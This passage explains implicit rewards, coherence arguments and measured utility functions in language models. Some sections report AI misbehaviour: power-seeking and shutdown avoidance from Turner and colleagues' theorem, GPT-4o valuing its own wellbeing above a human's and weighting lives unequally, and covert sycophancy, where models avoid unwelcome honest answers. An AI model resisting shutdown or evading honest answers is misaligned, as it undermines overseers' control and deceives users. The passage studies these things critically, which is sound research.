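π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The second line is the softmax function that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, so we may treat the logits as Q-values. Since a token leads to the next state s′ with certainty, Q(s, a) must equal the immediate reward plus V(s′). This gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call r the endogenous reward. Over a whole reply, all the V terms cancel except the first, leaving

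r(y) = ln π(y | x) + V(x)

The endogenous reward of a reply is therefore the logarithm of its probability plus a constant for each prompt. In the earlier four-word example, this constant is V at the first word, which is 2.01. "The fish" has probability 0.297 and a total reward of 0.80, and "all the" has probability 0.264 and a total reward of 0.68.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that next-token training maximises the same quantity as one method of inverse reinforcement learning, so the logits of an ideally trained model are a solution to the problem that method poses. *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the proof and concludes that pretraining builds a reward function for "the logical consistency of the data". This conclusion goes beyond the proof. The proof equates reward with log probability, so a misconception that appears in the training text more often than its correction has a higher reward.

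The identity also holds for any logits. *Direct Value Optimization* states the general proposition that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. If we computed V and r from the logits of a network with random weights, its policy would be exactly optimal for r, even though it produces gibberish. The policy also does not determine the reward of each token. Adding 5 to every logit at the position after "all" changes no probability, but it lowers the reward for "all" by 5 and raises the reward for the next token by 5. This is the potential-based shaping of the previous section. Calling the logits Q-values therefore provides no evidence that the network estimates future reward.

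Treating the endogenous reward as evidence of quality requires assuming that the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for some true reward. Under this assumption, Li, Xu and colleagues prove that for two replies of H tokens, the preference probability computed from the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most Hε/2, where ε is the model's largest error in the log probability of any token. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for replies of 1,000 tokens the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002. The soft-optimality assumption is doubtful for web text, because its many authors want different things.

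Li, Xu and colleagues also prove bounds on how far a model falls short of the ideal policy. The bound grows with the square of the reply's length for the original model, but only in proportion to the length after reinforcement learning on the model's own endogenous reward. The formula for r(y) implies that with the entropy bonus in place, the best policy would be the original model, and training would change nothing. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the single most likely reply, so training sharpens a distribution that the model already has. As Li, Xu and colleagues point out, a second round would add nothing.

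### What the recovered rewards achieve

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on RM-Bench, a benchmark of reply pairs in which one reply is better. The endogenous reward picked the better reply 70.2% of the time. The best of three methods that prompt the same model to act as a judge scored 64.6%, and the best of four specially trained reward models scored 70.1%. On the hardest pairs, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. The chat model had already had preference training, so the result does not show what next-token prediction achieves alone.

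The reward also changed with the prompt. With instructions for academic writing before the question, the model's endogenous reward agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences and 52.6% of preferences about entertainment. With instructions for entertainment, and the same weights, it agreed with 30.4% and 72.1%. The endogenous reward is therefore not one fixed ranking, and an evaluator who extracts it under one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) should expect a different ranking under another.

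Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. In one example from Li, Xu and colleagues, the original model starts producing nonsense partway through, including stray Python code, while the retrained model gives a short, clear solution. Sharpening could produce this kind of gain without the model learning any new mathematics.

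*Beyond Imitation* uses a different formula. Li and colleagues calculate each token's reward by subtracting its log probability under a half-trained copy of the model from its log probability under the fully fine-tuned model. In their example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. When they changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward and the rewards for most other tokens did not change. They then trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on this reward, with GPT-4o as the judge. The new models won between 55% and 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models they started from. Without the half-trained copy as a baseline, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%. The reward is then just the log probability, which is never positive, so each extra token can only lower a reply's total and the reward favours short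 replies.

Wulfmeier and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They fine-tuned models on summaries, translations and mathematics, computed the rewards of the models' own outputs and correlated these with standard measures of quality. For models trained by next-token prediction, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. They were between 0.17 and 0.65 for models trained with a method that adds a term tying each token's log probability to the values of the states before and after it, and that also trains on some of the model's own outputs. A difference between the tests may partly explain why RM-Bench gave a better result. Next-token training leaves the constant V(x) arbitrary, which doesn't affect RM-Bench because the constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, but it doesn't cancel when outputs are compared across prompts, as Wulfmeier and colleagues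 did.

### Why language models make poor implicit reward models

If an implicit reward described what a model values in a reply, it should give similar scores to replies that mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues tested this by training pairs of reward models that differed only in how they computed the reward. Each pair started from the same language model and used the same comparisons and loss. The explicit reward model applied an extra layer to the model's internal representation of the whole reply, while the implicit one used β ln(π/π_ref).

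In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

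Razin and colleagues attribute the failure to how each update affects other replies. In an explicit model, the effect depends on how similar the replies' internal representations are, and paraphrases have similar representations. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Certainly", because the two are alternatives for the same position. Likewise, lowering the probability of "No" can raise that of "Never".

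They also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. The table shows the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Replies reworded, or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
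| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models do worse when the wording changes but can do better when the subject changes, so their rewards are more than noise. The results still make it risky to read an implicit reward as a set of values. An evaluator who does so should at least check that the ranking stays the same when the text is paraphrased or translated.

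In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model did not generate a single correct route. Someone who took the implicit reward as the model's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would generate correct routes. The implicit reward can differ from the model's output in this way because it measures change in probability relative to the reference. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, the route's implicit reward is 2.3β, but the model will still almost never produce it.

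### Where real training departs from the equations

The formula for π* assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Suppose the three-reply example also includes a nonsense string with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and a reward of 30 from a faulty reward model. Its weight in the formula is 10⁻⁹ × e³⁰, or about 10,700, against 3.14 for the three sensible replies together. The optimal policy would therefore output the nonsense more than 99.9% of the time. A real training run would probably never sample the nonsense and so could not reinforce it, which means the resulting policy depends on which replies were sampled during training.

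Such faulty scores are hard to rule out. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model has to score many texts unlike any in its training data. They also note that small changes in wording can shift its scores substantially.

Developers also limit each step of training, commonly by clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one update. Many runs also stop early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference. For the same distance, the penalty yields more measured reward but no more of the true quality that the reward stands for. *Beyond Imitation* provides a direct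 sign that training stops short of the optimum. Win rates were 2 to 9 percentage points lower when Li and colleagues included the V terms in the reward, although in theory those terms don't change which policy is best.

A model's final weights also reflect several rewards, which, as Pan and colleagues describe, developers may attach to whole replies, to steps of reasoning or to single tokens. If a developer trains on a reward R₁ with penalty strength β₁, and then on R₂ with strength β₂ from the new starting point, and both stages reach their optimum, the result is

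π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(R₁/β₁ + R₂/β₂)

where π_ref is the model before the first stage. The comparison with that model reveals only the sum. A reply may be likely because it scored well on helpfulness, on correctness or on both, and the final policy does not show which. To separate the two, one needs the weights from between the stages.

When developers leave out the KL penalty, the inversion fails completely. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 on wrong answers. The reward is 1 for either correct solution and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy with a penalty keeps the two solutions at 3 to 1, but without one, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its answers between them. Training might stop at 0.95 for the first solution, 0.03 for the second and 0.02 for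 wrong answers. With β = 1, the formula then gives the first solution an implicit reward 2.36 higher than the second, although the developer rewarded both equally. An evaluator could correctly predict from this that the model will usually give the first solution to this problem, but would be wrong to infer that the training reward favoured it, or to expect the model to give up a correct answer elsewhere to use the same method.

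## Must a capable model have a utility function?

Neither a model's behaviour nor the equations of its training single out one objective, but some argue that a very capable agent should still act as if it had a utility function. Their reason is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. An evaluator who accepted this argument could expect models to rank outcomes more consistently as they become more capable, whichever training method their developers used.

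### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem covers preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It uses the same four axioms as the analysis of the reward hypothesis. Below, X ≻ Y means the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means it likes X at least as much as Y.

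| Axiom | Requirement | A software agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Can't rank fast code against readable code, even if the fast code gets slightly faster |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Prefers Python to Java, Java to Rust, and Rust to Python |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any probability p above 0 | Prefers a safe fix to a risky one, but reverses if the client is equally likely to cancel either job |
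| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Rejects any chance of losing data, however small, for any improvement |

An agent's preferences fit a utility function u if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. We can construct u from the agent's choices. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Any other outcome gets the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

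Suppose an agent is indifferent between delaying a software update and releasing one with a 5/6 chance of working and a 1/6 chance of breaking. If a working update has a utility of 1 and a broken one has a utility of 0, delay has a utility of 5/6, or about 0.83. Releasing an update with an 80% chance of working has an expected utility of 0.80, so the agent delays. These are the utilities 1, 0 and −5 from the earlier update example on a different scale, since the theorem determines utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit.

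### From wasted money to expected utility

The theorem does not show that violating the axioms harms an agent. To argue that it does, people use money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards, like the circular fruit swaps described earlier. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person pays one cent to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. A thousand rounds would cost $10.

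Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the original slice would have left the person better off in one respect and worse off in none. The same reasoning applies to budgets. Suppose a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. The opposite choice would have saved two more lives and left $900,000 to spend. To rule out all such improvements, the administrator has to act as if a life had one consistent price, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky stresses that the administrator need not have any price in mind, so in the terms used here, the argument supports an as-if objective and not a represented one.

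The argument seems to have entered AI safety with a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, according to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the "EJT" of EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Omohundro held that a system can represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources without benefit. Thornley reconstructs the argument in three steps:

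1. An agent that no one can represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

One can doubt step 2 because avoiding every loss takes a lot of computation. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much, but replies that people might not be able to spot the losses a very intelligent machine still incurs, so the machine would look coherent to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives this difficulty more weight and argues that an agent with limited resources may do better by not maximising expected utility.

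### The missing argument for completeness

Thornley rejects step 1. He went through the results that people cite for it and found that none of them establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
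| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | A reason for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

An agent that has to choose will choose something, but its preferences can still be incomplete. It can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may remain undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. No utility function fits it, because the egg with the dollar would need a higher utility than the egg alone,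 while the album would need the same utility as both.

Such an agent seems vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with the egg and a dollar and may swap them for the album, since it prefers neither option. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, again without going against any preference, and end up a dollar poorer.

Under Thornley's solution, the agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

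He proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded an option B, because B is worse than an earlier option A, and left only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every available option would then be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

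In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers money pumps for all four axioms, including one for completeness in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose. This pump relies on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should matter to its choice. An agent that follows Thornley's rule violates this principle because it considers options it gave up. Thornley's point is that an advanced AI could do this, even if some would call it irrational. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the objection affects them too.

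Preferential gaps are easy to miss in tests of language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual preference data for forcing people to pick one of two responses without letting them mark the two as incomparable. A forced-choice test of a model has the same limitation. An evaluator could instead improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes. If the model samples its answers, the evaluator would need many samples and improvements of several sizes, because even without a gap, a tiny improvement might shift the probabilities too little to notice.

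### Do incomplete preferences fill themselves in?

A commenter on Thornley's post replied that an agent that follows the rule ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone, as if it had always preferred the album to the egg. Over time, its past choices could settle more and more comparisons. Thornley called this a good point that he was still thinking about. The reply applies to a language model only while the model remembers its past choices. A model without memory between conversations can choose the album in one and the egg in the next, so its preferences might look complete within a long task but not across separate ones.

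Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

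Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, the topping never changes, and the average value is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises the averages to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

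If one offer is more common than the other, the contract can keep the deal fair by randomizing. If they start with anchovy three times as often as with mushroom, David gives up his veto with probability one third. The chance of anchovy then stays at 75%, and the remaining 25% moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, and that an agent will tend to commit in advance to a complete ranking.

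Thornley had already noted that the veto rule leads to this kind of loss, but an agent with incomplete preferences can follow other rules. If it knows pepperoni will be on offer later, it can accept anchovy now and then trade up, without a contract and without ranking anchovy against the other two. An agent that can't look ahead will miss the better pizza, but it won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

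The incentive then has to come from something else that can look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell mention that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might shape the preferences of an agent that is short-sighted when it trades. They present their argument as a sketch, and it assumes that the committee members expect the same offers. Applied to language models, the argument makes the completeness of their preferences depend on whether training includes many tasks in which gaps in those preferences lower the score.

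### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which would make the conclusion empty even if all three steps were sound. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that behaviour an observer can explain as coherent may still conflict with the agent's actual preferences.

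Grace's example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and gets no more than the $5 membership offered. Someone could invent a utility function that rates this exact sequence highest. But if the assistant's internal workings favour saving money and better gym access, and weigh the two inconsistently, the assistant or its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace thinks this would probably produce a less wasteful version of the same assistant, not one that values strange sequences of purchases. Since waste gets in the way of any goal, she expects greater coherence to bring more goal-directed behaviour.

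Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts explains that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. A deployed language model with frozen weights cannot alter its preferences, except within its context.

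Grace names two other routes: selection by the process that creates an agent, and competition between agents. Both could affect language models. Reinforcement learning penalises a coding agent that keeps making and undoing the same edit until it runs out of steps. But it does not penalise a model for recommending one library in one conversation and a rival library in the next, unless a grader compares the two. We should therefore expect models to be more coherent in how they use time and money within graded tasks than in their answers to unrelated questions.

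### What a utility function over outcomes would predict

If a model had a fixed utility function over outcomes, an evaluator could predict much more than whether it wastes money. Rewording the model's options without changing their consequences would not affect its choice. The model would also trade one good for another at consistent rates. For example, if its utility were the number of tasks it finishes, and a shutdown would prevent it from finishing ten tasks, it would give up one task to lower the risk of shutdown by 20 percentage points, because the lower risk would let it finish two more tasks on average.

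Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues generalised the point about shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options available. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or continue and then choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different utilities to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest utility in 6 of them. An optimal agent therefore continues in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases, although none of these utility functions assigns value to survival itself. If continuing led to 99 outcomes, the share would be 99%.

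Several of the assumptions may fail for a trained model:

- The policy is optimal. Real training stops short of the optimum.
- Each assignment of utilities counts equally. Developers do not pick objectives at random, and can reward a model for stopping when someone asks it to.
- Utility depends on outcomes. If it depended only on which tokens the model wrote, every first token would lead to equally many texts of a given length, and the count would favour none of them.

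The theorem therefore supports worries about power-seeking only conditionally. Applying it to a particular model requires evidence that the model has goals about outcomes in the world, and that training has not selected one of the exceptions.

### Are next-word predictors bound to be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues, to the contrary, that no amount of training can turn a next-word predictor into an expected-utility maximiser, because picking a likely answer is different from picking a valuable one. He assumes that a model's answers to related questions reflect a single distribution over what is true, and that the model is uncertain about probabilities and preferences.

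Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model spreads its probability over three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When asked about each event in a separate conversation, the model outputs 30% for A and 40% for B under greedy decoding. For "A or B" it outputs 30%, because the last two hypotheses agree on that figure and together have a probability of 0.6. A model that bets accordingly will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and will sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. These trades leave it $40 down. If A or B happens, it wins $100 and owes $100, and if neither happens, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 in every case.

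Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.4 to the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, and 0.2 each to B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B and C ≻ B ≻ A. When asked about one pair at a time, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. Under greedy decoding it always makes these choices, so its preferences form a cycle.

These examples show that incoherence is possible, but Goldstein claims that it is inevitable once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. This is wrong for greedy decoding. In one counterexample, A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the model chooses X over Y with a probability equal to X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. It favours A over B with a probability of 0.60, B over C with 0.67, and A over C with 0.75. A single distribution over rankings produces all three numbers, and it gives each of the six possible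 rankings some probability but none more than a third. The model meets both of Goldstein's assumptions, yet its greedy choices never form a cycle. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the logarithms of the weights as utilities.

With sampling, this model would still give cyclic answers to the three questions 20% of the time. Whether that counts against its having a utility function depends on how much random variation one allows. Goldstein rejects the description "maximises utility, with some noise" because the token probabilities already explain what a model does. In the counterexample, however, the token probabilities follow from utilities plus noise, so the two explanations do not conflict. He leaves open whether such a theory of noisy choice could fit language models.

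His argument is also weaker for models after post-training. Goldstein considers fine-tuning irrelevant because a fine-tuned model still outputs a probability for each token. But he defends the assumption of uncertainty on the grounds that human text contains varied claims about any topic and that training penalizes extreme predictions. Reinforcement learning can use a different objective. Suppose developers score forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The best answer is then the average over the three hypotheses, which is 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The first two figures sum to the third, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from learning to give these answers.

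Goldstein notes that the argument does not apply within a single conversation, where the model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. He suggests that the agent, if there is one, may belong to the context and not to the model. An evaluator looking for money pumps should therefore try the same trades both in one conversation and in separate ones.

The amount of incoherence also depends on how uncertain the model is. If any single ranking has a probability above one half, greedy choices follow that ranking and can't form a cycle. Suppose instead that a model samples its answers, and gives A ≻ B ≻ C a probability of 0.9 and the reverse ranking 0.1. Its three pairwise answers will then form a cycle 9% of the time, or about 1% of the time if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Goldstein does not estimate how uncertain real models are, so only measurement can show how often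 they cycle. He suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI, but this would be much harder if the AI kept a record of its earlier trades.

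## Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Since early 2025, several research groups have measured how consistent models' preferences are by having them choose between pairs of options thousands of times and fitting utility functions to the answers. The fits are often good, especially for larger models, but they depend on how the researchers ask the questions and how they handle inconsistent replies.

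### From forced choices to numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. In one pair, the options are saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The answers are elicited preferences, because the choices have no consequences. The researchers sent each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model favoured each outcome.

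They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the probability is about 0.76. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which direct preference optimisation also uses, is the main alternative. It gives each outcome a single number, and a difference of 1 means a probability of 0.73.

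The fit is a real test because the same numbers have to account for every pair. If a language model prefers x to y 73% of the time, and y to z 73% of the time, each gap in utility is 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The gap between x and z should then be 2, so the model should prefer x to z 88% of the time. If it usually picks z, no utilities can reproduce all three preferences. A menu of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, and a Thurstonian model describes them with 1,000 numbers. A good fit therefore compresses the behaviour, unlike a utility function that just lists what the language model did.

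Testing whether a model's choices fit a utility function requires comparing separate prompts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that softmax sampling is mathematically the same as adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and picking the highest total. Any model's choices within one prompt therefore fit a noisy utility function, with the logits as utilities. It remains an open question whether the same utilities still fit when the options are paired differently, reordered or reworded.

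### 500 outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. To reduce the number of queries, their program refitted the utilities after each round and focused on pairs of outcomes with similar utilities and few earlier comparisons.

As a proxy for completeness, they measured how confidently a model favoured one outcome over the other, and found that larger models were more decisive. The proxy is imperfect because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but is not decisive, and because forced choices can hide preferential gaps.

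The evidence on transitivity is more direct. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately as models grew. Utilities that the researchers extracted from the larger models' internal activity predicted choices almost as well.

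A model can rank outcomes consistently without maximizing expected utility, which also depends on how it chooses between gambles. A Thurstonian model infers utilities from how noisy the choices are, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between lotteries, and the two scales may differ. Suppose the fitted utilities of receiving $0 and $100 are 0 and 2. If the scales agree, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 1. If each option's utility has a variance of 1, the language model would then choose the gamble over nothing, and the certain $100 over the gamble, 76% of the time in each case.

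Mazeika and colleagues ran this comparison and found that the average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. A model could pass this test by doing the arithmetic in the prompt, so they also used events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. This error also fell with capability, with a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is the study's best evidence that models' preferences fit expected utility, though the match is not exact.

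In another test, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios with two starting states and two end states. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. Larger models' utilities for the starting states were closer to those calculated from the endings' utilities and probabilities. The match was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely. The models may have relied more on what usually follows from hard work than on the stated probabilities.

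One result is evidence against a fixed utility function. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum later, and GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which divides a sum due in *n* months by 1 + *kn*. If *k* is 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth $982 now, so $1,000 now is better. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $455 and the $1,080 is worth $470, so the larger sum is better. An agent that always counts delays from the present would therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, then change its mind as the payments approached. People often discount this way too.

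### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering* concerns human lives. The researchers elicited utilities for saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a ln(N) + b

Setting two countries' utility curves equal gives an exchange rate between lives. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

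A weak preference can produce a high exchange rate. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*, so a rate of ten to one requires this quotient to be 2.30. With *a* = 1, the difference in *b* is 2.30, and a Thurstonian model with variances of 1 would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. With *a* = 0.1, the difference is only 0.23, and the probability falls to 56%. In the second case, the rate is high mainly because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. Reports of exchange rates should therefore include how often the model chose each side when the numbers were equal.

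### Choosing a task and then doing it

People often choose differently from how they say they would, and models might too. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore required 20 models from ten providers each to carry out the option it picked. They ran three experiments and fitted Bradley–Terry models with an extra term for any tendency to pick the first or second option.

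| Experiment | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tedium | A shorter or a longer version of the same task, with twice as many items in the longer one | Models avoided the longer version more often when the task was tedious |
| Questions | Two questions from different categories, mostly from the website Quora | Models preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgments or recommending products |
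| Occupational tasks | Two work assignments from different sectors, taken from the benchmark GDPval | Professional and technical services ranked highest, real estate lowest |

The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Since longer tasks also need more text, Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds at equal output length. The difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. The correlation among the nine that don't was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

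In the second experiment, a model's favourite category typically scored over 600 points above its least favourite on the Elo scale used in chess, so the favourite would win about 97% of the time. The favourite was usually a category the researchers called "leisure". For this category, they let models write about anything, then worked out questions that would prompt similar texts. They also estimated the effect of single features while holding others constant. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so it would win only 14% of the time against an otherwise equal question.

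Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving the unwelcome answer instead of flattering the user. The effect was weaker when they used the majority view of all 20 models, rather than each model's own judgment, to decide which questions were uncomfortable. The models may also have been avoiding something else that such questions have in common. The result suggests that evaluators could test for sycophancy by giving the model a way to avoid the question, which ordinary sycophancy benchmarks don't do.

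The models' rankings were surprisingly similar, with a median correlation between two models of 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for occupational sectors. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Simon Goldstein, a co-author of the study, has argued that next-word predictors can't avoid incoherence. The trend suggests that the number of cycles can become small, but it does not refute him, since some remain.

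Requiring the model to do the task it chooses means that its choice affects what it does next. The researchers compare this to experiments in which people receive what they choose, and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows whether sorting 160 words is any burden to a model. In the occupational experiment, the software also stopped each response after 300 tokens, although the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

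### Sharing, investing and waiting

Economists have fitted more specific utility functions, with parameters for fairness, risk and patience. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, had open-weight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides what share *p* of a pot of money to give to another. They used the utility function

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

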